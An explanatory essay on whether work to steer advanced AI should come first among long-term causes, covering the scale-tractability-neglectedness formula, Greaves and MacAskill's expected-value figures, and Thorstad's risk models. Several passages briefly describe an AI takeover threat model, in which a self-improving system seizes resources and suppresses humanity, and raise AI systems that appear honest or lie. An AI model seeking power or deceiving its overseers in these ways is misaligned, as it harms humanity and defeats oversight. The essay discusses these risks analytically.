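# Can the Course of Advanced AI Be Improved, and Should It Come First Among Long-Term Causes?

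## What is being compared, and how

Cause prioritisation means deciding which problems should receive the next unit of money or work, based on how much good it would do. Governments and philanthropists often choose between projects within one area, such as health. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes the choice between areas as arguably more important and less studied. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement took shape about fifteen years ago around the principle of giving money or time to major causes as effectively as possible. Its members now disagree over how much priority the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should have over other causes.

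A donor might have $1,000 to give, and a graduate might have a year of work to offer. The donor could buy bednets, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a 2026 guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that some health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, so the gift would cover a third of that cost. The donor could instead fund campaigns for farm animals. The guide describes one that cost around $85 million over ten years, persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and has so far kept about 1 billion birds out of cages. That is about twelve hens per dollar. Forbes Hrvatska's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa* opens with a fundraising appeal in which the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel quoted a similar figure, ten per dollar.

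The value of pandemic prevention is harder to estimate because it depends on a pandemic that may not come. The money could pay for stockpiles of protective equipment, or for sequencing the genetic material in waste water to detect new viruses early. With AI, the donor has even less evidence, because nobody will ever be able to count the lives the donation saved. The $1,000 would buy a little of a researcher's time on keeping very capable systems under human control. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work in this field.

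Marginal returns are the good done by the next dollar or hour, rather than the average for those already spent. The standard example, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, is childhood vaccination. It is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already put great effort into it, so a new donor may find little left to fund.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. 80,000 Hours illustrates what sets such risks apart with two hypothetical nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people but from which civilisation recovers, and one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if we count only the people alive today, but far worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards.

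How much those later people should count is an ethical question. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends an axiological version, about the value of actions, and a deontic version, about what people ought to do (Thornley, *Summary*). Giving AI high priority does not depend on accepting either version. In its list of pressing problems, 80,000 Hours says that even without any concern for future generations or animals, AI and pandemic risks would plausibly still come first for anyone who expects transformative systems as early as 2030, because these risks threaten people already alive.

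Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn the wide range of tasks a human can. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities, either could in principle arrive without the other.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers cannot write those aims in directly. They train a system by adjusting a vast number of internal settings so that outputs they like become more likely. As 80,000 Hours points out, this means they reward behaviour that looks honest and have no direct way to reward honesty. Even a perfectly aligned system could do great harm if the person it obeys wants to seize power.

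### A formula for good per dollar

Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky, then working at the charity evaluator GiveWell, began to judge causes by their importance, their tractability and how few others were working on them. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the idea a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the history in the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and 80,000 Hours took it up. In that form it reads:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

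The terms on the right are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that an extra dollar makes, which is larger when the problem receives less already. "Share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

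An invented case shows the formula at work. Disease A costs the world 1 million years of healthy life each year. Charities spend $10 million a year on it, and doubling that sum would remove 10% of the harm. Scale is 1,000,000 healthy years; tractability is 10% for a 100% increase, or 0.1; and one extra dollar raises spending by a ten-millionth. The product is 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 for each year of healthy life. Disease B does ten times the harm and has the same $10 million behind it, but doubling the money would remove only 0.1% of the harm. Now the product is 10,000,000 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000,000, which is 0.001 healthy years per dollar, or $1,000 for each one. The bigger problem is the worse buy by a factor of ten. If charities were spending only $1 million on disease B, and a doubling still removed 0.1%, the price would fall to $100 and the two diseases would tie. (The sums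 spread the effect of a doubling evenly over its dollars, a simplification, since early dollars usually buy more than late ones.)

Differences in tractability this large are plausible. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling resources might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and about 1% where it is slow.

Ageing is a real cause that somewhat resembles disease B. 80,000 Hours estimates that it is responsible for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its underlying causes. It would therefore rank above most other causes on scale and neglectedness. But a donor who looked only at those two factors would miss that many scientists think ageing is very hard to solve, which is one reason so few work on it. General biomedical research is also much larger than research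 aimed at ageing itself and probably accounts for most of the progress, so doubling the direct effort would add less than the small number of researchers suggests.

The same may be true of AI. Some people, often employees of AI companies, expect developers to deal with the dangers as a normal part of building their products. If they are right, the thousand or so specialists are a small part of the total effort, and adding one more matters less.

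A problem can be tractable even if work on it is not certain to succeed. The formula uses expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so it treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a certain 10% reduction. This rule particularly suits AI work, which often depends on a small chance of a very large effect, but many critics of the method object to it.

Before any multiplying starts, someone has to set an exchange rate between different kinds of good. 80,000 Hours uses a scoring table that puts a 0.1% cut in the risk of extinction on the same row as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, for example by curing cancer. It describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain. A person who gives future generations less weight would move the extinction figure down by several rows, which would change the ranking of causes.

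The scores also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. Malaria scores better than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of global health. Similarly, one well-chosen part of AI safety might outscore "AI" as a whole, and comparing that part with all of pandemic prevention would be unfair. Because of these weaknesses, 80,000 Hours claims reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems' scores differ by a factor of about 100. It does not believe the 10,000-fold differences that its scores sometimes produce.

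### Two questions about AI

People who argue about AI and the long-term future often conflate whether extra effort changes how advanced AI turns out with whether AI should dominate the plans of people who want to do good.

The question about effort concerns counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. A safety technique that a company would have found for itself a month later has almost no counterfactual effect, even if it is useful. A law that passed only because campaigners pushed for it may have a large effect, though a badly drafted law can be worse than none. The size of a danger does not determine how much additional effort would reduce it. AI could be the greatest risk in history and still, like ageing, be a problem on which the next dollar does very little.

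Even if extra work would clearly improve the course of AI, that wouldn't settle whether it dominates other causes, because it might make AI somewhat safer and still do less good per dollar than pandemic prevention. "Dominate" can also mean at least three different things.

Coming first can mean that AI takes the largest share of any single cause, though perhaps well under half of the total. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are among the best-known funders of AI safety. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of the more than $4 billion they have donated has gone to global health, though their grants for AI safety are growing.

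A stronger claim is that nearly all resources should go to AI. 80,000 Hours has come close to this in its own work. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping people manage the arrival of AGI safely, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI. It does not recommend this focus to everyone, because a person may achieve a hundred times as much in a role that suits them better, even on a lower-ranked problem.

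Finally, AI can be a factor in every plan, including the plans of people who give it no money. 80,000 Hours advises someone who works on factory farming to ask whether advancing AI will shrink that problem or make it worse. AI could have this kind of dominance even if no one could steer it, because a charity with a thirty-year programme would still need to plan around it. By contrast, giving AI the largest share of a budget, or nearly all of it, makes sense only if the money would change the outcome.

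Greaves and Tarsney (2023) draw similar distinctions for longtermism in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They note that the usual argument concerns small sets of risks and choices, and ask separately how many interventions, decisions and resources the view should govern. Likewise, a donor can agree that the next $1,000 should go to AI safety, given how little the field receives today, but deny that the next $10 billion should.

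### What steering AI covers

Attempts to change the course of AI take several forms, and supporters of one are often lukewarm about another. Technical safety research tries to align AI systems, or to keep them from doing harm if alignment fails. One branch, interpretability, studies how a trained system's parameters produce its behaviour, partly in the hope of detecting when it is lying. Law and policy work includes regulation, international agreements and advocacy for both. Qureshi (2026) calls for governance and international cooperation alongside safety research in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. Forbes India lists policy advocacy and lobbying among the work that Tuna and Moskovitz support.

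Company practice is how developers test a system before release, how well they guard it, and how much they disclose about its behaviour, whether or not a law compels them. Competition works against all of this, because a company that devotes computer chips to safety research cannot use them to get ahead of its rivals.

Slowing development can be as modest as keeping the ability to switch off a large data centre when a system behaves alarmingly. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. Preparing society means making the world outside the laboratory better able to cope with what AI brings. This includes defences against engineered pandemics, since AI may make biological weapons easier to build. It also includes safeguards against a small group using AI to take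 power, and early thinking about whether digital minds could deserve moral concern.

The forms of work overlap. 80,000 Hours argues that heavy investment in alignment research is worthwhile even if alignment proves impossible, because people would find that out sooner and have a stronger case for a pause. But evidence about one form of work doesn't readily apply to another. If an experiment shows that a new training method makes a system more honest, that gives no reason to think a treaty would hold.

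Progress on AI risk is also much harder to verify than progress on global health, pandemics or factory farming, as 80,000 Hours concedes. No trial can compare a world with safety research to one without it, so the case has to rest on several kinds of indirect evidence. Expected-value arguments can show how small a reduction in risk would justify its cost if the future is very large, but not that anyone can achieve that reduction. Formal models show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and how much it changes when they do. Cost estimates use beliefs about progress to calculate the cost of reducing risk by a given amount, so they are only as good as those beliefs. Experiments provide the most direct evidence that a safety technique changes what an AI system does, though a result on today's systems may not hold for more capable ones. The history of other technologies can show whether deliberate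 effort has ever redirected an invention driven by money and rivalry, but no past invention closely matches AI. The record of recent laws, company commitments and campaigns can show what people changed in institutions, but much less often whether the danger fell as a result. Surveys and forecasts collect the judgement of people who know the field, which is most useful when they have a record of being right, but nobody has such a record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

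## The expected-value argument for putting AI first

The expected-value case for putting AI first multiplies the number of people who may live in the future by the amount a sum of money lowers the chance of losing that future. Greaves and MacAskill set out the best-known version in a 2021 working paper, which reappeared as a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). All the numbers attributed to them here come from the working paper. The historian Wenzlhuemer cites the published chapter in *Dreaming in millennia*, a hostile essay from 2026. He puts the cautious estimate of future people in the "hundreds of trillions". The working paper's lowest figure is a hundred trillion, so the low estimate seems not to have changed much between the two versions.

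Greaves and MacAskill compare what a society could do for people living more than about a century from now with the most it could do for people before then. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They doubt that any well-evidenced way of helping people soon does much better. They leave out farm animals to avoid comparing species.

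### Effects that fade and states that last

The obvious objection is that nobody can plan that far ahead. According to the washing-out hypothesis, the expected effects of our actions fade so fast that near-term effects matter most. The actual effects need not fade, since a trivial choice today may change who is born in 500 years. But nobody can foresee whether those effects will be good or bad, so they plausibly cancel out in an expected-value calculation.

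Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions. They need only one option, open to society now, whose expected effects last, and they look for one that involves persistent states. A persistent state is a set of conditions that the world, once in it, will probably not leave for an extremely long time. If there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world has entered neither but may soon enter one, then anything that shifts the odds towards the better state has an effect that lasts as long as that state does.

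Extinction is the clearest case of a lasting change, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill argue that advanced AI could produce others. In a takeover, a system with roughly human abilities designs better versions of itself until it far exceeds people at nearly everything. Resources and protection from interference would help it achieve whatever aims it has, so it has a reason to seize control and to eliminate or suppress humanity. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian country develops such a system first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and an AI army make rebellion hopeless, and before the leader dies he hands power to a machine built to share his goals. The machine would not age and could copy itself as easily as people now copy software.

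The step from "could take power" to "would keep it for as long as civilisation lasts" has the least support. Greaves and MacAskill base it on an unpublished manuscript and reasoning about what software can do, and there is no past regime with an immortal ruler to learn from. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) have since argued in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and distributions of power can also become fixed without an existential catastrophe. If they are right, shaping what AI makes permanent could matter even if no such catastrophe occurs.

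### From a large future to lives per $100

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future people. For the lowest, 10¹⁴, they assume that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as other mammal species last, with 10 billion lives per century. Thornley reaches the same total from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable. The middle estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as the lowest anyone could reasonably hold.

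The high estimates come from scenarios that may be very unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total, whatever happens in the other 99.99% of cases. Even a 50% chance that nobody lives after us would only halve that total. Greaves and MacAskill include the two lower estimates because they understand why a reader would distrust a conclusion that depended on galactic settlement.

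They then need to know how much a dollar changes the odds, but they concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. They start from expert opinion, which tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1% to 10%; in one survey of 352 AI researchers, the median was 5%. To be cautious, they assume only a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They also estimate, without a survey or trial to support the figure, that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of those catastrophes.

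Cutting a 0.1% risk by 1% lowers it by 0.001 percentage points, so $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 reduction in existential risk. At that rate, $100 buys a reduction of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). That is worth as much as saving a trillion lives with 10²⁴ future people, a million lives with 10¹⁸, and 100 lives with 10¹⁴.

Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for asteroid impacts and pandemics, where the data are better. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, which by 2012 had cost $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost up to $1.2 billion more, and the chance that one hits Earth in the next century is about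 1 in 150 million. For pandemics, they take a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction over a century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth.

| Use of the money | Risk reduction per $100 | Lives per $100 with 10²⁴ future people | With 10¹⁸ | With 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Past asteroid survey | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
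| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems against pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest population estimate, pandemic work falls just short of bednets and further asteroid detection falls far short. The past asteroid survey beats bednets by a factor of two, but donors can no longer fund it. AI is therefore the only one of these options still open that beats bednets on this estimate, and it also has the weakest evidence.

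### Where AI's lead comes from

Counting a vast number of future people strengthens the case for work on AI over bednets, but not over pandemic prevention, because the calculations for AI and pandemic prevention both multiply by that same number. The comparison between those two depends on how much each reduces risk per dollar, and in these calculations work on AI reduces it about 5,500 times as much.

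Greaves and MacAskill do not break this ratio down, but their inputs are enough to do so. They put the risk from AI at 0.1%, which is 22 times their figure for pandemics. Removing 1% of the risk costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics, a ratio of 250. Multiplying 22 by 250 gives 5,500. If removing 1% of the risk cost the same for both, the ratio would fall to 22.

Some gap in price is defensible, because early funding usually achieves more than later funding, and in 2020 the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, Open Philanthropy, was spending under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument and say they are unsure whether the argument would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

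But this comparison favors AI. The $250 billion pays for a general strengthening of health care that was not designed to prevent extinction, and the figure is at the extreme upper end of the projected cost range, whereas the AI money is assumed to be "carefully targeted." Greaves and MacAskill also set aside the method that gave the highest pandemic risk. They describe their pandemic figures as very conservative, which is fair in a comparison with bednets but puts pandemic spending at a disadvantage in a comparison with AI.

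Other risk estimates change the comparison less than one might expect. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. On those figures AI is only about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but the 250-fold difference in price still gives it a roughly 800-fold advantage. AI's advantage over further asteroid detection, more than three-millionfold, is much harder to overturn because a large impact this century is so improbable.

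### How wrong the 1% could be

Spending on AI safety would still match bednets if it were far less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assume. Their inputs imply a break-even point, though they do not calculate it. With 10¹⁴ future people, $100 saves 100 lives if spent on AI safety and 0.025 if spent on bednets, a ratio of 4,000. The two would therefore be equal if $1 billion spent on AI safety averted only 0.00025% of catastrophes instead of the assumed 1%. If every dollar worked as well as the last, removing the whole danger would take $100 billion at the 1% figure and $400 trillion at the break-even figure.

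Even a sceptic's estimate of the expected benefit of AI safety spending may exceed the break-even figure. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that $1 billion would achieve nothing, and gives a 0.1% chance to its working as well as Greaves and MacAskill assume. In expectation, the money then averts 0.001% of catastrophes, which is four times the break-even figure. To resist the argument, a sceptic has to think success is even less likely, think the work might do harm, or reject expected value for probabilities this small.

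The pair say their argument fails if there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, because $100 would then save only 0.001 lives. They call this combination unreasonable but admit that the matter is contentious. They also assume that if humanity survives AI, it will usually survive later threats. Models in which risk continues give a much smaller expected future.

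Wenzlhuemer compares the procedure to the Drake equation, which multiplies mostly unknown factors to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending signals. He writes that such arithmetic "structures ignorance so that it resembles knowledge". In *Against longtermism*, the blogger vmasrani (2020) had objected to an earlier draft on the grounds that anyone could use the method to strip any charity of its funds "by fiddling with the numbers". The objection is strong when the argument depends on the size of the future, because a bigger guess about space settlement can outweigh almost any doubt about AI. It is weaker when AI is compared with pandemics, because that guess no longer matters and the two sides have to argue about risk and price.

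Greaves and MacAskill also argue that even if every current project is hopeless, society could pay for research to find a better one or save the money until one appears. They think it would be strange to be nearly certain that no such project will ever exist. This is a good reason not to give up on the far future, but it doesn't support spending on AI in particular.

### If only living people count

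Greaves and MacAskill do not consider the case where future generations count for nothing and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. On their inputs, $100 reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which saves 0.008 lives in expectation. That is $12,500 per life, about three times what it costs to save a life with bednets.

The result reverses if the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%. Then $100 spent on AI saves 0.08 lives, or one life per $1,250, which is about three times as many as the same money saves through bednets. The two are equal when the risk is roughly 0.3%. Most of the expert estimates that Greaves and MacAskill cite are higher than that, so someone with no interest in the far future could still put AI ahead of malaria.

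But the margin for error is now very small. The 1% assumption could be 4,000 times too optimistic before bednets did as much good as safety work if we count 10¹⁴ future people, but only about three times too optimistic if we count only living people and put the risk at 1%. The answer then depends on evidence about whether safety work succeeds.

AI also loses its large lead over other catastrophes, because every death now counts, even in a catastrophe that humanity would recover from. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that preventing nuclear war would cost $1,250 per life saved, the same as AI at a 1% risk. This estimate is at least as uncertain as the figures for AI. It assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war this century and 5 billion deaths if it happens, and it takes the cost of reducing the risk from work on biological threats.

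### What a government would pay

Governments in rich countries spend much more than $4,000 to save a life, so AI work can be less cost-effective and still meet their standard. Shulman and Thornley make that case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. US regulators derive the value of a statistical life from estimates of what citizens will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million.

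Shulman and Thornley estimate that a ten-year package of measures would cost less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they use Ord's estimates to calculate a risk of about 1.85% over the decade. They judge that the package would cut this risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support that figure by arguing that it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the world might be, given what we know.

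A reduction of that size saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even to them alone. MacAskill made a similar point in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), where he estimated that the US would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of everyone in the country dying.

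This argument supports the package as a whole, but AI accounts for at most $10 billion of it, about 3% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. They give no separate benefit figure for AI, but at their prices, spending $10 billion on it would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply a reduction about six times larger, if all of it came within the decade.

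So the same AI work can pass a US cost-benefit test and still lose to bednets when only living people count. Worldwide, the package would save about 5 million lives in expectation, or one for every $80,000. At the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the cost per life falls to $16,000. Both figures are far below the $7 million used in the US test but well above the $4,000 for bednets. A philanthropist can fund bednets instead, an option that a government spending its own citizens' taxes may not have.

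Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument for public policy partly because they think the longtermist one "overshoots". If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices now for a minuscule reduction in risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters would not accept.

They also expect that taking only the precautions that pass a cost-benefit test would sacrifice little safety, because precautions overlap. In their illustration, safer research and early detection would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Whichever is adopted first cuts the risk by half a percentage point, and the other then cuts it by only a quarter of a point. If AI safety works similarly, the case for spending the next $10 billion is much stronger than the case for spending the $10 billion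 after that.

### Which moral views support the argument

Greaves and MacAskill's totals are based on a total utilitarian view, on which an extra happy life makes the world better. Many people instead hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On such views, extinction may harm only the people it kills, because those who would have lived later never exist to lose out. The far-future case for asteroid and pandemic work then mostly disappears.

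The case for putting AI first need not rely on the value of creating future lives. After a takeover or under an entrenched dictatorship, a huge population may still exist and live badly, and preventing that would improve future lives. It would also matter to a pessimist who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness and who might not mind extinction. The argument fits risk aversion and extra concern for the worst off at least as well as it fits utilitarianism.

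Some positions defeat the expected-value argument. On strict person-affecting views, futures that contain different people can't be compared, and almost anything done about AI would change who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reject these views as implausible for that reason. Discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later would also defeat the argument, since even a modest discount rate shrinks any benefit to almost nothing over thousands of years.

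Using AI takeover to answer person-affecting objections weakens the expected-value argument more than it first appears to. After a takeover, the population may consist almost entirely of AI systems, whose lives matter only if such systems can be conscious. But the estimate of 10¹⁴ future people gives digital minds no weight. Someone who combines that cautious estimate with a person-affecting view can therefore count only the futures in which humans live on under a machine or a dictator. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers both those futures and the ones in which everyone dies, and they do not say how it divides between them.

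Greaves and MacAskill add a moral premise to get from the arithmetic to an obligation, since the arithmetic alone does not create one. In Thornley's summary, when some actions have far better effects than all others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint, we should perform one of them. A donation to AI safety can meet those conditions. Because the premise does not require ruinous sacrifice, it is easier to accept than the policy Shulman and Thornley warn against, but it also justifies less.

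## Models in which reducing risk is worth far less

Even if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, something else may end it a century or two later. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) calculates how that possibility affects the value of reducing risk now. Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts expected value and the total utilitarian view for the sake of argument, so his dispute with writers such as Greaves and MacAskill is about the arithmetic. Many longtermists believe both that existential risk this century is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad sets the risk at 20%, close to Ord's estimate of one in six, and argues that a risk that high makes the astronomical value harder to defend.

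### Constant risk

Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity gets the value of this century with probability 1 − r, the value of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

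At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. A world that survives gets v for this century and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The value of the action is therefore:

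fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the level of risk cancels out. Halving the 20% risk is ten times as likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect to survive only a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only v, the value of one century.

One v is still a great deal, since it includes everything good in the lives of billions of people over a hundred years. But small cuts in risk no longer have enormous value. A cut of one trillionth is worth a trillionth of v, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

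A large risk may take more work to halve than a small one, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. If f stands for such a cut, its value is fv/r, which falls as risk rises. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%.

### Growing value and lasting protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because they may hold more people with better lives. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it is worth N² times as much, the value is fv(2 − r)/r². Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a fixed speed. A 10% cut in this century's risk then has these values:

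| Growth in value per century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 75 million v |

Growth helps much less when risk is high because humanity probably won't survive long enough to benefit. Under quadratic growth, the twentieth century from now is worth 400v, but at 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving to the end of it. With the same growth, raising the estimate of risk from 0.2% to 20% per century lowers the value of the same proportional cut in risk by a factor of about 11,000.

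Protection that lasts for several centuries also adds little value. If every century has the same value, removing all risk for N centuries adds only N centuries of value. An action that cut the risk in every future century by a fraction f would be worth (f ÷ (1 − f)) × (v/r), where v is the value of a century and r is the starting risk per century. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could have effects like these millions of years from now.

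### The time of perils

A different assumption can reconcile high risk with astronomical value. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that learn to limit their most dangerous inventions and others that perish.

Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries at risk r, after which the risk falls to a lower level, r_l, for good. A safe future is then worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Humanity reaches it with probability (1 − r)^N, because it has to survive N dangerous centuries in a row. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the first of them from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. The chance of reaching safety therefore rises by fr(1 − r)^(N−1). The full value of the action is:

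fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

The term before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, and it is always smaller than fv. Any astronomical value has to come from the term with V_SAFE.

Take a risk of 20% for two centuries, followed by 0.1% per century, and an action that cuts this century's risk by 10%. The safe future is worth 999v. The action raises the chance of reaching it from 64% to 65.6%, and 1.6% of 999v is about 16v. Thorstad's drafts give 160 centuries for this case in the prose, but their own table and formula give 16; the figure of 160 belongs to a later risk of 0.01%. The value falls quickly as the dangerous period gets longer:

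| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, almost nothing done now affects whether humanity reaches safety. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

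When the dangerous period is short, the ordinary intuition that bigger dangers deserve more effort can hold. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N, so with two dangerous centuries, a given proportional cut in risk becomes more valuable as the risk rises, until it reaches 50%. With only one dangerous century, the cut's value is proportional to the risk.

### Why risk might fall

Thorstad doubts the hypothesis. People attribute today's high risk to technology having become powerful enough to destroy humanity, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore have to explain why risk would fall by a factor of hundreds and stay low. Thorstad examines three explanations.

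One possibility is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But some countries already contain over 15% of the world's people. Thorstad argues that merging nations that each have at least 5% of the world's population into one actor would multiply the number of people it cares about by at most twenty, and that this is far too small an increase.

Another argument for the hypothesis comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In the model, this can eventually drive risk towards zero. Thorstad considers the argument among the best for the hypothesis, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the threats from AI and engineered pathogens come from technology. The result also depends on societies dividing their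 resources optimally, which they may not do when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

Settlements on other planets would help protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are many millennia away.

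Thorstad seems to have become less confident between versions. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) calls the hypothesis "probably false", while the later paper calls it "questionable". Both versions leave out the explanation that matters most here, which is that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. In a footnote, Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated for the space of a paper.

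This omission matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to put AI first. If advanced AI arrives this century and settles humanity's fate either way, N is 1. With a 20% risk now and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting the current risk by a tenth is worth 20v, and with 0.01% afterwards it is worth 200v. But an authority strong enough to hold risk that low for a million years would have much in common with the permanent dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill fear. The future is worth V_SAFE only if that authority lasts a very long time and is good to live under.

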